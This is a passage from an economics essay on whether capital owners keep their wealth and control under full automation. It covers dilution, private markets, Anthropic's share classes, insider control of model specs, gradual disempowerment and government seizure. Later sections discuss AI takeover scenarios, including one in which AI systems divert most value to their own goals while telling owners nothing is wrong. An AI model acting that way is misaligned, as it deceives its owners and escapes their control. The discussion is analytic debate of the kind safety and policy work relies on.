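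Millidge argues that index funds would miss most of the growth in an economic revolution, because they hold established firms and most of the growth goes to new ones. An index fund holds shares in hundreds or thousands of listed companies, so investors don't have to guess which will succeed, but nobody can buy shares in every start-up, even in Silicon Valley alone. Some of the best start-ups also need very little outside money. A successful website could grow on its own revenue, so its founders had no reason to sell much of it. Some early industrialists similarly borrowed a little to buy one factory and used its profits to buy the next.

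Stock market records give an idea of how far existing shareholders can fall behind economic growth. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, compared dividends with economic growth in 16 countries. Between 1900 and 2000 the American economy grew by 3.3% a year after inflation, but dividends per share grew by only 0.6%. Existing companies kept issuing shares, and new companies kept joining the market. For every share that existed in 1926 there were 5.49 by the end of 2001, not counting share splits. Someone who bought 1% of the whole market in 1926 and spent all the dividends would have owned less than 0.2% of it by the end of 2001.

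In *Economic growth and equity returns* (2005), the finance professor Jay Ritter explains that when growth comes from new firms funded by people's savings, existing shareholders don't receive the gains.

Dividends fell behind economic growth in all 16 countries, though only slightly in Sweden. The gap averaged 2.3 percentage points a year in countries that escaped serious destruction and 4.1 points in those devastated by war, because rebuilding took so much new capital. Bernstein and Arnott suggested that very fast technological change could hurt shareholders in the same way, since obsolescence destroys the value of equipment "as surely as bombs and bullets".

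These figures describe owners who spend their dividends. With dividends reinvested, American shares returned 6.7% a year after inflation, about twice the economy's growth rate. Ignoring taxes and fees, an owner who reinvested everything for the whole century would have become about 25 times richer relative to the economy. If they had spent every dividend, their dividend income would have fallen by 93% relative to the economy. An owner could have kept pace with growth while spending about 3.3% of their wealth each year. Even in the war-torn countries, average returns of 4.0% exceeded average growth of 2.7%. So Millidge is right that growth dilutes passive owners, but those who spent little enough could usually avoid this.

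### Firms that the public can't buy

Reinvesting protects owners only if they can buy into whatever is growing. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They attribute the increase mainly to firms whose value lies in ideas and technology rather than equipment. Outsiders find such firms hard to value, and publishing the details would help the firms' competitors. Small investors can't investigate for themselves, so they offer less for the shares than a large private investor would.

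Firms list on the stock market largely to reach more investors. If a few people held nearly all the wealth, firms would gain little by listing to attract everyone else's savings.

A small number of new firms also grow extremely fast, largely by taking customers from established ones. While the new firms are private, the gains go to their founders, early employees and private investors. Somebody with an index fund misses these gains and owns the firms losing customers.

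Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 is a recent example. Before then, ordinary savers could own a small stake in the company only indirectly, for instance through shares in Amazon or Google, which had both invested in it. The listing should eventually bring Anthropic into the index funds that many Americans hold in their pension plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

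When Anthropic went public, existing shareholders and employees already owned most of its value. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees' shares and options were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the issue price of $83. The options had an average purchase price of $2.91. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that these two venture capital firms each held about $25 billion in shares after the first week. The listing raised $81.3 billion, which bought new investors less than a tenth of the company. Anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 13% by the end of the day.

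One spectacular success is weak evidence of what private investors usually earn, because most start-ups fail. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist, 2026) measures the gains from innovation more broadly, as the estimated value of American companies' patents minus what the companies spent on research. For listed firms, it estimates a patent's value from how the firm's share price moves when the patent is granted. For private firms, it uses the value of similar patents held by listed firms. By this measure, private firms' share of the gains rose from 16.5% in 1979 to 38.9% in 2015.

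Over the same period, the richest 1% of Americans increased their share of wealth by about 13 percentage points. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist built a model in which only the richest 1% can invest in private firms' innovation, and it produces nearly 9 points of that increase. In the model, the increase would have been about 4 points if private firms' share of the gains had stayed at its 1979 level, and less than 1 point if everyone had earned the same return. The model assumes unequal access, so it can't prove that unequal access caused the increase, but the effect is large enough to take seriously. The result also means that the richest owners have gained from private markets, while ordinary shareholders have lost ground.

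Unequal returns would matter much more in a fast-growing economy. If small investors earn four-fifths of the rate of return that large ones do, and all of them reinvest everything they earn, then at returns of 4% and 5% the small investors' wealth takes 72 years to halve relative to that of the large ones. At 40% and 50%, it takes ten years. But AI might narrow the gap in returns, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge, by helping outsiders to value private firms or by making it cheaper to pool small savings.

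### How value leaks to buyers and newcomers

Value leakage is the part of newly created wealth that goes to someone other than the existing owners. Millidge argues that owners could prevent it only if they had a monopoly and charged each customer the most they would pay.

Suppose one owner controls all the computing power and can supply it at no cost. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. The buyer who values it most would pay almost 100 for a unit, the next slightly less, and so on. The owner's revenue is Q × (100 − Q), which peaks at 2,500 when they sell 50 units at a price of 50. The buyer who would have paid almost 100 therefore gains almost 50. Across all buyers, these gains total ½ × 50 × 50 = 1,250, a third of the 3,750 in value that the sales create.

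If the owner could sort the buyers into two groups and charge them different prices, 67 and 33, the owner would earn 3,333 and the buyers would keep 1,111, or a quarter of the total. With n well-chosen prices, the buyers keep 1/(n + 2) of the total. To reduce the buyers' share to 1%, the owner would need 98 different prices and would have to know which one to charge each buyer. If several owners competed, prices would fall and the buyers would keep more.

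Landlords used to know what a farm would yield, so they could set a rent that took nearly all of the surplus. They were much less sure what a factory on the same land would earn, while the industrialist who wanted to build it could estimate this fairly well. Millidge adds that bargaining power shifts during a transition, because many people have money to invest and very few know how to run the new kind of business. Investors then compete for founders, who get better terms.

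In the past, owners have not captured most of the value of new technology. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business kept only about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations after the Second World War. Most of the rest went to consumers as cheaper and better products.

Yet capital owners didn't lose anything like 98% of their share of wealth. Gains that leak to consumers dilute owners' share only when consumers invest them. Somebody who pays less for a lamp has more light, or more money to spend on something else, but doesn't usually buy shares with the savings.

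### How fast a leak would dilute owners

Millidge gives an example in which owners lose 1% of value to newcomers in each round of growth. If this means they keep 99% of their previous share each time, their share after n rounds is 0.99^n, which falls to about half after 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents today probably capture less than 50% of the value. If owners kept half of their previous share each time, they would have about 0.1% of the total after ten rounds.

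This arithmetic probably exaggerates the danger, because it applies the leak to everything owners already have. Newcomers mostly get rich from new wealth. Suppose instead that a fraction e of the new wealth from the owners' capital leaks to newcomers, who keep everything that their own capital goes on to create. Whenever the world's wealth grows by 1%, the owners' wealth grows by only (1 − e)%. By the time the world's wealth has multiplied by M, the owners' wealth has multiplied by M^(1 − e), so their share is

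share = M^(1 − e) / M = M^(−e)

| Owners' remaining share | 1% leaks | 10% leaks | 50% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10-fold growth | 98% | 79% | 32% |
| After 1,000-fold growth | 93% | 50% | 3% |
| After 1,000,000-fold growth | 87% | 25% | 0.1% |

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows what e would be in an AI economy or whether it would stay constant. But they suggest that a 1% leak is close to harmless, while a 50% leak would eventually make the original owners' share insignificant, even though those owners would be about 32 times richer after 1,000-fold growth. That much growth takes about 234 years at 3% a year, or ten years if the economy doubles every year, as in Binder's model.

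The formula also assumes that the old owners never invest in the newcomers' businesses. If they could always buy in on equal terms, and so received half of all new wealth, including what the newcomers' capital creates, their share would never fall below 50%. If they could not buy in, the same leak rate would leave them with almost none of the world's wealth.

If the wealth that existing owners lose goes to founders, employees or customers, humans still own everything. For humanity as a whole to lose share, as Millidge predicts, AI systems would have to be able to keep and invest what they earn. Today the law treats an AI system as property, so whatever it earns belongs to its owner. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes a system in which AIs own property and humans could live entirely off their own investments.

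The best objection to Millidge is that full automation could stop newcomers from overtaking old owners. Newcomers have been able to do this because nobody can buy another person's talent outright. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2020) presents a model in which shareholders miss some of the gains from innovation even when they own the innovating firms. Part of the gains goes to the inventors, who cannot sell a claim on ideas they haven't had yet. But if the inventor is an AI system, its owner can sell shares in it before it has invented anything.

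Trammell and Patel therefore expect this source of turnover to disappear once the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital". If they are right, the industrialists and Silicon Valley founders are a good guide only to the next few years, while people still start the AI companies. One commenter on their essay disagrees and expects the human share of capital to go to "roughly 0", citing Millidge and arguing that AIs will have better information than human investors. But the AIs would also need some way to keep the profits.

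### Which owners would lose first

People whose main asset is an ordinary house would probably be among the first to lose some of their share of the world's wealth. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel use this comparison to show that most houses aren't valuable for their land. Buyers pay for the building, which slowly wears out, and in cities they also pay to be near other people. Being near an office would be worth much less if nobody worked there. The house would be as pleasant to live in as before, but its owner's share of the world's wealth would shrink. Many of these people have no other wealth to rely on, since 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

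Shareholders could lose their position by spending too much. Today, someone who wastes an inheritance can rebuild their savings from wages. Under full automation they would have no wages to save, so Trammell and Patel think a family could essentially never recover from a spending spree.

Owners could also fall behind by taking too little or too much risk. Suppose an investment doubles in a good year and halves in a bad one, while cash earns nothing. Three owners each keep a fixed share of their wealth in the investment, rebalancing every year, over a century of fifty good years and fifty bad ones.

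| Part of wealth in the investment | Wealth after 100 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times |
| 50% | 361 times |
| 100% | unchanged |

The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to risk to make your wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Here it gives 50%. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly this way would almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. Most rich families don't invest this way, partly because they would hate to lose a large part of their fortune in a bad year.

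Even owners of AI hardware could quickly lose much of their wealth if they lived off the rent as a landowner can. If AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, as Albrecht thinks they could, someone who bought $1 million worth and reinvested none of the rental income would have chips worth about $170,000 after five years.

### When machines are plentiful and something else is scarce

Owners who keep buying the newest machines could still lose if everyone else does the same. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Saint-Jacques, 2022) develops this idea from Benzell and Brynjolfsson's earlier paper, *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*. It argues that digital technology provides cheap substitutes for many kinds of ordinary labour and capital, so growth depends on a third input that computers can't copy. If production relies enough on this input, better machines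 can lower the price of capital and its share of income, and the gains go to whoever has the scarce input.

The titles suggest that the scarce input could be exceptional people. Under full automation it would have to be something else, because machines could do the work of geniuses too. One reader of Laine's essay replied that "capital" would become too broad a category to be useful, because value would shift to bottlenecks such as chip factories, electricity and rare minerals. But these are also capital, and their owners would gain at the expense of other owners, so this argument gives no reason to expect capital owners as a group to lose.

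People who own only machines could suffer severe losses. By Trammell and Patel's figures, natural resources now receive around 5% of the world's income. Suppose we replace labour in the earlier production function with a fixed supply of natural resources, weighted at 5%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, machines and resources are complements.

| Number of machines | Total output | Resource owners' share of income | Income of machine owners |
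|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 16 times | 9 times | 46% | 5.2 times |
| 100 times | 17 times | 84% | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 20 times | 98% | 0.4 times |

The machine owners do well at first, but by the last row they earn less than half of what they earned at the start, even though the economy produces 20 times as much.

The elasticity of 0.5 is made up, and the result depends heavily on it. Albrecht mentions that robots might mine their own materials and generate their own power, which would make returns fall more slowly. Some bottlenecks would be temporary. If chip factories earned enormous profits, investors would build more of them, but the supply of land is fixed. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to stay low for a long time, but they presume it would eventually reach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

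Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more favourable result for the owners of machines. In his model, output eventually becomes proportional to computing power, for a given amount of human work, so each added chip earns as much as the one before. Trammell and Patel also think returns would stay high under full automation. These views are compatible with the table if resources are plentiful for the first few decades and scarce later. To be safe in both periods, an owner would need to hold land or mineral rights as well as machines.

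Returns could also fall if there are too few customers. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a case in which most people have no money and the rich already have everything they want. Firms would then cut production and investment, even though technology would let them produce more. Imas also cites a model, "Robots Are Us", in which automation lowers wages, so workers save less and the capital stock shrinks. In both cases, owners would lose in absolute terms. These outcomes seem unlikely if the rich save most of their income and can keep finding profitable things to build, as Trammell and Patel expect.

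### AI shares as insurance

People who worry that AI will leave them behind can buy shares in AI companies, which should do well in scenarios where their other income falls. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) studies how much investors might pay for this protection. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, outlined the argument and had AI agents produce most of the paper, including the model.

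In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it. Their consumption falls by a quarter, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends grow by only 20%.

Investors will pay extra for shares that pay out when they most need the money. If the chance of such an AI advance is 0.1% a year, they pay $10.40 for each dollar of annual AI dividends and $9.80 for each dollar of other dividends. If the chance is 1%, they pay $26.50 and $13.30. The premium is smaller if the advance might also cause human extinction, because the shares would then be useless. With a one-in-five chance of extinction, the prices in the 1% case fall to $20.50 and $12.00.

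The protection is only partial because households can't buy founders' stakes, shares in private firms or shares in firms that don't exist yet. If they could, they would be able to insure themselves fully, and most of the premium on AI shares would disappear.

Few households could afford to protect their income fully with listed shares alone. Suppose an advance in AI halves a family's wages and multiplies its AI dividends by 3.2. To keep its income at $100,000, the family would need to be getting about $18,500 of that from AI dividends before the advance. At $26.50 per dollar of dividends, the shares would cost about $490,000, or nearly five years' income. At $10.40 they would cost about $190,000, so protection is much cheaper for people who buy before others start to worry.

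Buying protection also costs investors money if the advance never comes. In the model in *Winners and Losers* (2017), an earlier version of the one in *Left Behind*, investors buy shares in growing firms as protection even though those shares earn low returns on average.

Chen chose the model's numbers for illustration, and AI shares could be expensive simply because investors expect large profits. His comparison with real share prices is also loose, since it uses the whole NASDAQ index to represent AI companies. But access is a real problem, and it affects small owners most. Somebody with a billion dollars can buy into private AI firms directly, so they need the overpriced insurance less.

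## Owners who keep their shares but lose control

A share in a company usually gives its owner a claim on the profits and a vote on who runs the company. Somebody who buys AI shares as insurance mainly wants the profits. But the people who run the company decide how much to pay out, how many new shares to issue and what price to accept if someone offers to buy the company. A shareholder with no influence over these decisions could keep every share and still receive little of the profits.

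### The separation of ownership and control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the owners of large American companies no longer ran them. They studied the 200 largest companies outside finance and judged that managers controlled 44% of them, because no shareholder owned enough stock to challenge the managers. The biggest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of 1% of its stock.

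Even a large shareholder can find it hard to remove a manager. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove Robert Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, over his conduct in the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. Rockefeller's side held only about 15% of the stock, so he had to run an expensive campaign for other shareholders' votes, which he won.

Small shareholders rarely campaign to replace a company's managers, because other shareholders would get most of the benefit. Suppose new managers could make a $100 billion company worth 10% more. Somebody with $10,000 of shares would gain $1,000, which wouldn't pay for a serious study of the company, let alone a campaign.

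Managers still can't ignore their owners completely. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning only about 0.02% of the shares, because some of the giant index-fund companies backed its candidates.

Beren Millidge expects AI to widen the gap between owners and managers. Managers already know far more about their own firm than investors do, and care more about it, because most investors hold shares in many firms. AI managers might also think faster than any human owner and coordinate more easily with AI systems at other firms. Millidge thinks they could control the economy in practice well before humans lose legal ownership of it.

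### What a shareholder has to be able to do

To control a company, its shareholders must be able to see the accounts, judge them, vote, replace the managers and make the managers accept the result. If each of these five abilities worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work together only 59% of the time. At 70% each, the figure would be 17%.

Accounts can be false even when a leading auditor has approved them. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. At a company run by AI, auditors might have to check millions of contracts that AI systems negotiated with one another. They would need AI to read them, and might have to rent it from the company that supplied the AI managers. But an AI auditor could read everything, whereas human auditors mostly check samples.

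Honest accounts don't help much if the owners can't tell a good decision from a bad one. Suppose AI managers report a $50 billion loss and describe it as an investment in a new kind of chip. A human owner who can't follow the engineering has to rely on another AI system's opinion.

Most people who own shares through an index fund leave the voting to the fund company, and shareholders usually elect directors only once a year. If AI managers worked 50 times as fast as people, they could do 50 years of human planning between elections. Owners could vote every day if they let AI systems vote for them, but then they would have to supervise those systems as well.

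A threat to replace managers works only if the company can run without them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. If AI systems did the employees' work, a board could dismiss an executive without fearing a walkout. But an AI manager might be harder to replace than a person if nobody else understood the business it had built.

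Even a clear vote may not be enough to remove a manager. In June 2020 the board of Arm China, a chip-design company, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu. He refused to go and kept the company's official seal, which a Chinese company uses to sign binding documents. He stayed in charge for almost two years. At an automated company, the administrator passwords could be as important as that seal. If whoever held them refused to hand them over, the owners would need a court order, and police or machines to enforce it.

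Owners would have AI advisers too, which should help with the first three tasks. If the advisers were as capable as the managers, they could catch a lot of waste and fraud, but the managers would still have an advantage because they would decide which records to keep and which questions to answer. AI advice would help even less with replacing managers, which requires an alternative, or enforcing a vote, which requires a working legal system.

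### Losing a stake through complexity

Insiders might also take wealth from other owners through transactions too complicated for the losers to challenge. A long-term investor needs investments that grow, enough information to choose them and some way to defend them. AI will probably make capital more valuable, and choosing investments doesn't require much skill if you buy a broad fund and hold it. Defending a stake is harder because you have to notice that somebody has wronged you and then prove it in court, and both require records that people trust.

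Suppose insiders own 60% of a company worth $100 million. They use another company they own to buy the remaining 40% for $28 million instead of $40 million. The insiders gain $12 million, and the other shareholders lose 30% of their investment. Today those shareholders can often ask a court to set a fair price. But if the company's main asset is an AI system that only the insiders understand, the court may not know what a fair price is.

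Insiders could also avoid sharing profits by paying themselves through something other than dividends. For example, a company might hire its most important investors and give them huge salaries instead of paying dividends to all shareholders. This would particularly harm small shareholders, because the large investors who normally protect them would benefit from the arrangement.

Some sophisticated owners have already lost most of their stake through paperwork. Eduardo Saverin, who co-founded Facebook, owned about a third of it in late 2004. He signed documents that reorganised the company, and a few months later it issued new shares that cut his stake to less than a tenth. He sued, and Facebook settled.

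Cheap, convincing fakes could make this kind of loss harder to detect. Malware might show an investor false share prices and false news reports that explain them, then redirect her to a fake helpline when she calls her broker. She might sell her shares for far less than they are worth, or never find out that she had grounds to sue. Even if she suspected something, she might not be able to tell which of her sources were real.

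Deceiving an owner doesn't change the official record of what she owns. For centuries before photography, people defended their land titles with witnesses, paper deeds and public registers. Most small shareholders also own the same kind of shares as pension funds and insurers, which can afford good lawyers and good AI. Complexity therefore seems more likely to cause a steady loss than a sudden one, as long as the registers and courts keep working and the large investors don't make separate deals.

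### Voting rights in AI companies

Some AI companies have given public shareholders very little control from the start. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who owns it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
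| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on a few matters |

The trust chooses a majority of the directors, and the co-founders have enough votes to choose the rest. Even if all public shareholders voted the same way, they would therefore lose any vote that the founders opposed. The filing states that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

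The founders could keep this power while owning very little of the company's stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 10% of the company in total. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they would then own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general votes.

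With a 2% stake, the founders would lose only $2 of every $100 the company wasted. They might still run it well because they care about its mission or their reputations, but their shares would give them little reason to.

The founders' power has limits. If most of them can't agree how to cast the Class F vote, it is divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust to take over after that. He notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

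Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to serve AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A shareholder who wants safe AI might prefer this arrangement to one where investors could force the company to cut corners, but that shareholder would still be giving up control.

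Investors bought the shares anyway. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company estimates it will keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Buyers had some reason to expect good returns even without votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

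We may not be able to predict from these returns how founders would treat shareholders after full automation. A company that expects to sell more shares has a good reason to treat its current shareholders well. An AI company with enormous profits and its own robot factories might never need to raise money again. It could then do without its outside shareholders as well as its workers, so both would have lost the same kind of leverage.

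Other founders have made similar arrangements. Whitehead and Nash (2026) report in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* that only the holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Elon Musk from his positions, and he owns about 91.6% of those shares. SpaceX has also moved its legal home to Texas, where shareholders need 3% of the stock, worth more than $50 billion in SpaceX's case, to bring some lawsuits against the board. Hoffman (2026) explains in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Meta has created shares without votes, which let Mark Zuckerberg raise money for AI without weakening his control.

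Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that AI companies use, has only one class of shares. Its co-founder Jensen Huang was its largest individual shareholder but had less than 4% of the votes, so he couldn't choose the board on his own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*). In November 2026 the board investigated his personal conduct, and Nvidia announced that he had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Within days he was reportedly hoping to return, but he didn't have the votes to reinstate himself.

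### Would insiders push the other shareholders aside?

Anthropic's shareholders can read the rules in advance and expect courts to enforce them, but the people who direct the most capable AI systems might eventually be able to ignore those rules. Scott Alexander and several critics have argued about whether a small group of insiders would do this, and whether an AI company's shares would still be worth anything if they did.

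Alexander thinks the existing order could survive if AI companies succeed in their current efforts to train models to follow a spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. He expects future specs to tell models to serve users, obey the law and defer to a corporate board, which would come to include government officials. Political leaders would then ask superhuman AI systems for advice and follow it. Money and property would last partly because the people in charge were rich and partly because nobody had time to replace the system.

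A chief executive who wanted the models to obey him personally would have to change the spec, and Alexander expects safety researchers, shareholders and the government to object. To do it secretly, he would have to replace the researchers with loyal and extremely competent people. They would then have to retrain the company's main models, probably over several months, without anybody reporting them. Alexander compares this to a hospital boss trying to get the staff to poison patients he dislikes. The executive would also risk prison, even though he could become a trillionaire without doing any of this.

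One critic replied that Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union largely by putting loyal people in important jobs, and that an executive could do the same and would need to buy off only a few people. Alexander answered that members of OpenAI's earlier safety teams had criticised its leadership, quit and founded competitors, which suggests that its chief executive couldn't count on their silence. He added that Stalin, unlike an executive, could have his critics killed, and that the plot would fail unless the company was far enough ahead to resist every other company and government.

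The people carrying out the plot might not recognise it as one. Another commenter imagined an executive who kept both the right to publish official updates to the spec and the digital key that made them valid. Each power would seem harmless, but at the right moment he could publish a new version and the models would follow it.

A more troubling possibility is that the company's leaders and staff act together against everyone outside it. Alexander's argument assumes that colleagues would expose a selfish boss, but they might keep quiet if they shared the gains. The group would have more to gain if it owned little of the company. Insiders who own 60% could increase their share of its value by at most two-thirds, while insiders who own 2% could increase theirs up to 50-fold.

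Whether insiders would take the risk depends on how much they value extra wealth or power. Suppose insiders with 2% of a company could seize all its value, but would lose almost everything if they failed. If they valued every extra dollar equally, a 3% chance of success would be enough. If they instead valued each doubling of their wealth equally, and failure would leave them with one hundred-millionth of what they have, they would need a chance of about 82%. Alexander's trillionaire probably reasons more like the insiders who value each doubling equally. His critics worry about people who value ruling the world far more than a trillion dollars.

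In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, a committee of technology executives and government officials controls the AI systems. Every member must approve any change to the systems' spec, and members can read the logs of one another's AI use, which makes it hard for any of them to plot against the rest. One critic called this committee a new ruling class that had replaced the shareholders. Alexander replied that some of its members might be the largest shareholders, and would want money to keep its value.

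In that ending, people with the right AI investments become billionaires or trillionaires, but even the richest have less power than the committee. So shareholders lose control, and they keep their wealth only as long as the committee continues to support them. If the members ever decided to divide everything among themselves, they might do it according to shareholdings because that is convenient. But an equal split among the members seems at least as natural, and it would leave the other shareholders with nothing.

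Alexander's case is stronger against a lone executive than against a broad coalition. A lone executive needs many people to keep a secret that hurts them, while a coalition can offer those people part of the proceeds. A coalition is also more likely to include large shareholders, who would protect their own property but not necessarily anyone else's.

### Could the people at the top lose control too?

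*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans in general could lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. Companies and governments would have less reason to serve people they no longer needed as workers, and AI could produce much of the culture that shapes what people want. Losses of economic, cultural and political influence could then reinforce one another.

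The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose power, but thinks those at the top would keep it unless the AI was misaligned, pursuing goals its makers and owners didn't intend. Some humans would still own capital after wages disappeared, and AI systems could invest it for them. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would also have truthful, superhuman AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Because there would be so few of them, these leaders should be able to agree on limits to competition. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

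Davidson expects power to go to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials, which would leave out the average capital owner. Somebody with $2 million in index funds could live very well in that world, but would have no more control over it than anyone else outside that group.

Kulveit replied that people can hold formal power without real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but kings have lost almost all of the large say they once had in how to spend the money. He also thinks that the head of a large institution often serves it more than controls it. If an AI system served the institution, its human leaders might end up approving whatever the AI proposed. A billionaire whose AI fund manager reinvested every dollar for him could be in a similar position, unless the system would sell the investments and give him the cash when he told it to.

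One commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. Later kings gave up powers partly because they knew what had happened to those two. The objection weakens the comparison, but some of the losses were peaceful. In 1760 George III handed over the income from the Crown's lands in exchange for a fixed yearly payment. The monarch still legally owns those lands but can't sell them or decide how they are managed.

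Leaders might also give up control knowingly. Another reply to Davidson suggests that some would accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years before AI took over. Others might have to make similar deals to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly because they differ on what counts as aligned AI. Kulveit thinks humans could lose control even to AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts reasonably well. Davidson would worry much less about such systems than about AI that seeks power. He also expects people to notice a gradual loss of control and use AI to help reverse it.

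Davidson describes one version of this scenario that he finds coherent but unlikely. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI systems that don't seek power but don't fully serve their owners either. Owners can't keep up without using these systems, so they keep delegating more to them. Many people persuade themselves that nothing is wrong, and prefer AI that tells them so. In the worst case, more than 99% of the value the systems produce goes toward the systems' own goals, and the owners get the rest.

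## Seizure and taxation by governments

Shareholders who lose out to insiders can go to court, as Eduardo Saverin did with Facebook. Owners have fewer remedies against a government, because it makes the laws and commands the police. A government can take a mine, or leave the owner with the deed and tax away most of the income. Yet most governments leave most private property alone, including many that could easily take it. This may be partly because taking it would cost them money, since the owners and their staff know how to run it.

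### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an American economist, developed this idea in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. Economists call his theory the obsolescing bargain. According to *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), a company has more bargaining power before it invests, because it has skills the country lacks and can go elsewhere, so the government offers it good terms. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it. Over the years local people learn the business, and the profits leaving the country may come to look excessive. The government then demands higher taxes or a share of the ownership, and may eventually take full ownership.

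Suppose a mine yields 20 a year with the owner's staff, and the state takes half, or 10, in tax. If the state seized the mine and lost those staff, it would keep the whole yield, but that would be only 8, which is 2 less than it collects in tax. So the owner is fairly safe from seizure, even if the state has a large army and no scruples.

Now suppose an AI system can run the mine almost as well as the owner's staff and produce 19 a year. The state would raise its annual income from 10 to 19 by seizing the mine.

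The state might not even need to seize the mine. To keep it, the owner has to leave the state at least as well off as it would be after a seizure, which means paying at least 8 in the first case and at least 19 in the second. The most the owner can keep therefore falls from 12 to 1. The owner could lose nearly all the income while still legally owning the mine.

Only the fear of losing future investment would then hold the state back. Suppose investors would open a second mine, also paying the state 10 a year, but only if the first owner keeps theirs. Seizing the first mine would gain the state 9 a year for ever, which is worth 90 today at an interest rate of 10%. The second mine would be worth 100 to the state if it started paying at once, but less than 90 if it started more than about a year later. At an interest rate of 50%, which is closer to what some economists expect under full automation,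 the state would gain more by seizing the first mine unless the second started paying within about three months.

Fast growth also gives the state a reason not to seize capital, because it makes future investment large compared with what the state could seize today. If investors planned four new mines, the state would do better to wait up to three and a half years for them before seizing anything, even at 50%. But this protects owners only if the state needs outside investors. If it could seize robots that build more robots, it could do its own investing.

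The state might also have to rent its AI from a foreign company that could switch it off, which would give that company the leverage the mine's owner had lost.

Some owners have kept their leverage over governments for a long time. When Chile nationalised its big copper mines in 1971, the American company Anaconda got nothing at the time, while its rival Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Eden and colleagues attribute this to the alliances Kennecott had built inside Chile and abroad. Banks and customers in several countries had a stake in its contracts, so they also stood to lose if Chile refused to pay.

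*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, a 1987 study by Stephen Kobrin of 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries, found that their bargaining position with host governments didn't weaken over time as that of mining and oil companies did. A government can seize a factory, but it can't seize the stream of new technology that the factory often needs from its parent company. The Mexican government had the most bargaining power over foreign car makers when they wanted to enter the market, and lost some of it once local suppliers depended on those companies.

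A data centre is more like one of these factories than like a copper mine. AI chips may lose most of their value within a few years, so a government that seized a data centre and couldn't buy new chips might soon have little of value left. This gives owners some protection against most governments, but much less against those of the few countries where companies design and make the chips.

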